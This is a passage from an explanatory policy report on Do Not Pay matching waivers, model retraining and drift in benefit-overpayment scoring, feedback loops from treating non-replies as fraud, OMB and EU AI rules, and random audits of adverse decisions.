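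Large programs soon used the waiver. OPM (2026), the federal personnel office, gave notice in August that it would match its retirement records. In September, the Department of Health and Human Services announced a single matching program for all the grants it pays through its central payment system. A day later, the Department of Agriculture announced one that includes five record systems, one of which covers food assistance, according to Learn Laws' *USDA Implements Department-Wide Do Not Pay Matching Program to Combat Improper Payments* (2026). The Treasury had set up a matching program for about 40 of its own programs in May, according to NACo's *Treasury publishes new Do Not Pay matching program notice*. The Treasury's matching program ends on the same day as the waiver, so it probably relies on the waiver.

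These notices differ in how firmly they restate the duty to verify. According to Learn Laws' summary of the Agriculture notice, a potential match is not grounds for adverse action until the department has independently verified it. The health department wrote only that the office making the grant will review the information and decide "whether additional action is needed." Both departments have the same duty, but an official who read only the health department's notice might not know that.

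### Is the waiver worth it?

Supporters can point to the nearly $162 billion in improper payments that the Congressional Research Service's *Centralizing Access to Data to Prevent Improper Payments* (2026) reports for fiscal year 2024. Recovering money afterward is difficult and sometimes costs more than it brings in, so it makes sense to check before paying. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service argues that waivers let agencies get accurate data quickly. MeriTalk reports that a pilot giving Do Not Pay access to Social Security's full death records produced nearly $109 million in net benefits in its first year. Death ends a person's entitlement to a pension, and an official can usually confirm a death with a phone call or a certificate.

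The evidence that matching agreements caused many of the losses is weaker. Agencies attributed $765.8 billion in overpayments between 2021 and 2024 to data access problems. About 73 percent of that came from agencies not checking data they could already access, which OMB classes as human error. Dropping the agreements would not directly fix that, though an easier system might encourage officials to check. Some of the rest was lost because the necessary data did not exist. Some agencies that use Do Not Pay also report that it does not reduce their improper payments.

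Privacy groups object to how much data the system will collect. In April 2026, USDA (2026) proposed allowing disclosures to Do Not Pay from 12 of its record systems. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center and 3 Organizations* (2026) opposed the change, arguing that the department had not defined which information was "relevant" and that the disclosures did not fit the purposes it had collected the records for. It also warned of a national databank, which the 1988 Act expressly did not authorize. OMB's memorandum limits each disclosure to elements directly relevant to improper payments, but someone still has to decide which elements qualify. Because these objections are to the disclosures themselves, they would remain even if every match had an agreement.

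Losing an agreement matters even when boards approve everything, because an agency has to write down in it what it knows about the accuracy of the data, and the agreement expires. The waiver also covers databases that join Do Not Pay while it is in force. In April 2026 the Treasury Department (2026) added the Numident, the source of the outdated citizenship codes in the SAVE dispute. The department had received three comments, all supportive, although one raised privacy concerns. An agency that starts using the new data will have to describe them in its data sharing agreement, but OMB does not require that agreement to include an assessment of their accuracy.

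### When a model changes after approval

Approval means even less for a learned system, because the system can change under the same agreement. Suppose Marsh's state combines federal wage records with its own files to calculate risk scores, and retrains the model every month. An 18-month agreement with a one-year extension could cover 30 versions of the model, and a four-year waiver could cover 48.

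OMB's examples of significant changes to a matching program include a new purpose or legal authority, new kinds of records or people, many more records, and different agencies. Retraining a model may involve none of these. The list is not exhaustive, so a board could treat a retrained model as a significant change, but only if it knows about the retraining. Even if the retrained model is as accurate overall as the old one, it may rank people quite differently, as happened with the two models in the university admissions experiment.

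An agency can change the list even more easily by moving the threshold. In the earlier example of a million recipients, lowering the threshold would raise the number of people flagged from 21,800 to 67,000. Only 6,000 of the 45,200 people added, or 13 percent, were overpaid. An official could make that change in a minute, without altering the data, the model or the agreement.

A model can also get worse when nobody changes it, because the world no longer resembles the data used to train it. This is called drift. Suppose the state starts filling in claimants' wages automatically from employers' payroll reports, and the share of recipients who are overpaid falls from 2 percent to 1 percent. If the model still catches 90 percent of overpaid recipients and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else, its positive predictive value (the share of flagged recipients who were actually overpaid) falls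 from 27 percent to 15 percent.

Drift can also change what an input means. Irregular earnings might have been a useful warning sign when few recipients had them. If local warehouses move thousands of workers onto variable shifts, the same input will flag people who report every dollar correctly. A test from two years earlier would not show this. Drift may be one reason Britain's housing benefit model did much worse after launch than in its pilot, though the reviewers and the mix of claims may have changed too.

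### Training on unverified findings

Retraining can make the errors worse if the agency treats past adverse actions as correct answers. A model trained on Michigan's unappealed fraud findings before the 2017 review would have learned to reproduce those findings, but the agency later reversed 70 percent of them.

Suppose an agency sends 1,000 letters a year asking recipients to prove that their payments are correct. Half go to people who move often and half to people with settled addresses. In each group, 10 percent are overpaid. Forty percent of the movers and 10 percent of the settled recipients don't reply, and overpaid people are as likely to reply as anyone else in their group. The agency judges every reply correctly but records everyone who doesn't reply as overpaid.

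The agency will then record overpayments for 46 percent of the movers it writes to, made up of the 40 percent who don't reply and a tenth of the other 60 percent. It will record them for 19 percent of the settled recipients it writes to. As a simple model of retraining, suppose the agency divides its letters between the two groups each year in proportion to the previous year's findings.

| Year | Letters to movers | Letters to settled recipients | Overpayments recorded | People actually overpaid |
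|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 325 | 100 |
| 2 | 708 | 292 | 381 | 100 |
| 3 | 854 | 146 | 421 | 100 |
| 4 | 934 | 66 | 442 | 100 |

By the fourth year, the agency sends 93 percent of its letters to movers, who are no more likely to be overpaid than anyone else. Its apparent success rate has risen from 32.5 percent to 44 percent, while the true rate has stayed at 10 percent. False findings have risen from 225 to 342. A manager who saw only the fourth column of the table would conclude that the system was improving.

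A real model would use many inputs and might not shift this gradually. If it flagged only the people with the highest recorded rate, every letter would go to movers in the second year. Either way, there would soon be almost no new information about settled recipients with which to correct the model.

To fix this, the agency needs three labels: confirmed overpaid, confirmed correct and unknown. If it trains only on the confirmed cases, the overpayment rate is 10 percent in both groups. Counting silent people as correctly paid would instead give rates of 6 percent for movers and 9 percent for settled recipients, which are too low. In practice, people who don't answer may be more or less likely to have been overpaid than those who do, so the agency would also have to track some of them down.

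The risk is realistic in Britain, where councils can count a review as successful when the housing benefit claim ended because the claimant did not reply. If the department trained a later model on those outcomes, the model would partly learn to predict who fails to answer letters.

### Newer rules for AI systems

OMB's rules for AI in federal agencies deal with testing more directly. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. It presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including deciding eligibility for federal benefits and detecting fraud against government services. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely impact, train its operators and monitor it for changes.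 They had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements.

The OMB memorandum comes closer to regulating a changing model than anything in the 1988 Act. Agencies must monitor changes to the system, its data and the setting in which staff use it, which should in principle catch both retraining and drift. But OMB lets the agency decide how much error is acceptable. An agency may also argue that a score used only to choose cases for investigation is not a "principal basis" for any decision. The memorandum applies only to federal agencies, so it does not bind Marsh's welfare office.

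The earlier memorandum, M-24-10 of March 2024, required agencies to give people better notice. When AI contributed to an adverse decision about someone, such as a denial of benefits, the agency had to tell that person, provide a way to contact the agency, and explain any right of appeal. The agency also had to offer human review and, where practicable, a way to opt out of the AI. Agencies had to follow these rules from December 2024 until OMB replaced them four months later.

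M-25-21 keeps human review and appeal, where appropriate, but drops the separate duty to notify the affected person. She may therefore be able to appeal a decision without knowing that the system played a part in it. If the decision came from a matching program, subsection (p) still entitles her to notice. Otherwise, her right to notice depends on her program's rules and the Constitution. Even the older memorandum did not require an agency to wait for her reply before acting.

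The EU AI Act's written requirements go further. Besides the human oversight and explanations discussed earlier, the Act requires providers of high-risk systems, including those that decide eligibility for public benefits, to manage risks, document the system, keep their data as free of errors as possible and monitor performance after launch. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using a high-risk system. For benefit systems, the provider checks its own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the system.

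A substantial modification to a system requires a new compliance assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. A provider could therefore get monthly retraining approved in advance. If a system keeps learning, Article 15 also requires developers to reduce the risk that its biased outputs will become its future inputs, which is the problem in the example of the letters. An agency that freezes its model and trains a replacement each year might argue that neither version "continues to learn," but the bad labels would still pass from one to the next.

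The 2024 text set August 2, 2026, as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the date for benefit systems to December 2, 2027, at the latest. Under the 2024 text, public authorities have until August 2, 2030, to make systems already in use comply, unless a significant change in design brings those systems under the rules sooner. An authority could therefore run an old model for years without meeting the new duties, but would face them earlier if it redesigned the model to fix it.

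### Random audits

None of these rules requires an agency to check a random sample of its completed adverse actions to estimate how many were wrong. The sample would have to include people who never replied, because a review of appeals leaves them out. An auditor who had not seen the score would obtain payroll records or other original evidence for each case and try to reach the person.

Suppose the auditor checks 400 terminations and finds that 40 were mistaken. The error rate is then about 10 percent, and probably between 7 and 13. If the agency repeats the audit every quarter, it will probably notice a rise to 15 percent, but it could easily miss smaller changes. It should draw a new sample after each major retraining or change of threshold, and use larger samples if it wants to compare groups.

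A second sample, drawn from all recipients, would show the base rate and the overpayments that the model misses. With 1,000 people and a true rate of 2 percent, the agency would expect to find about 20 overpaid. A sample of that size is large enough to detect a tripling of the rate, but not a fall of a quarter. The confirmed results would also provide training labels that do not depend on whom the last model flagged.

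American agencies already sample payments to estimate how much they pay improperly, but those samples miss people whose benefits have stopped, because they no longer receive payments. The quality-control rules for federal food assistance are a better precedent. Under them, states also sample cases in which they denied, suspended or ended benefits, and check whether the decision was right. These reviews were not designed to test a model, but a state that recorded which version of a model had flagged each person could use them to see whether more families were losing benefits by mistake under the latest version.
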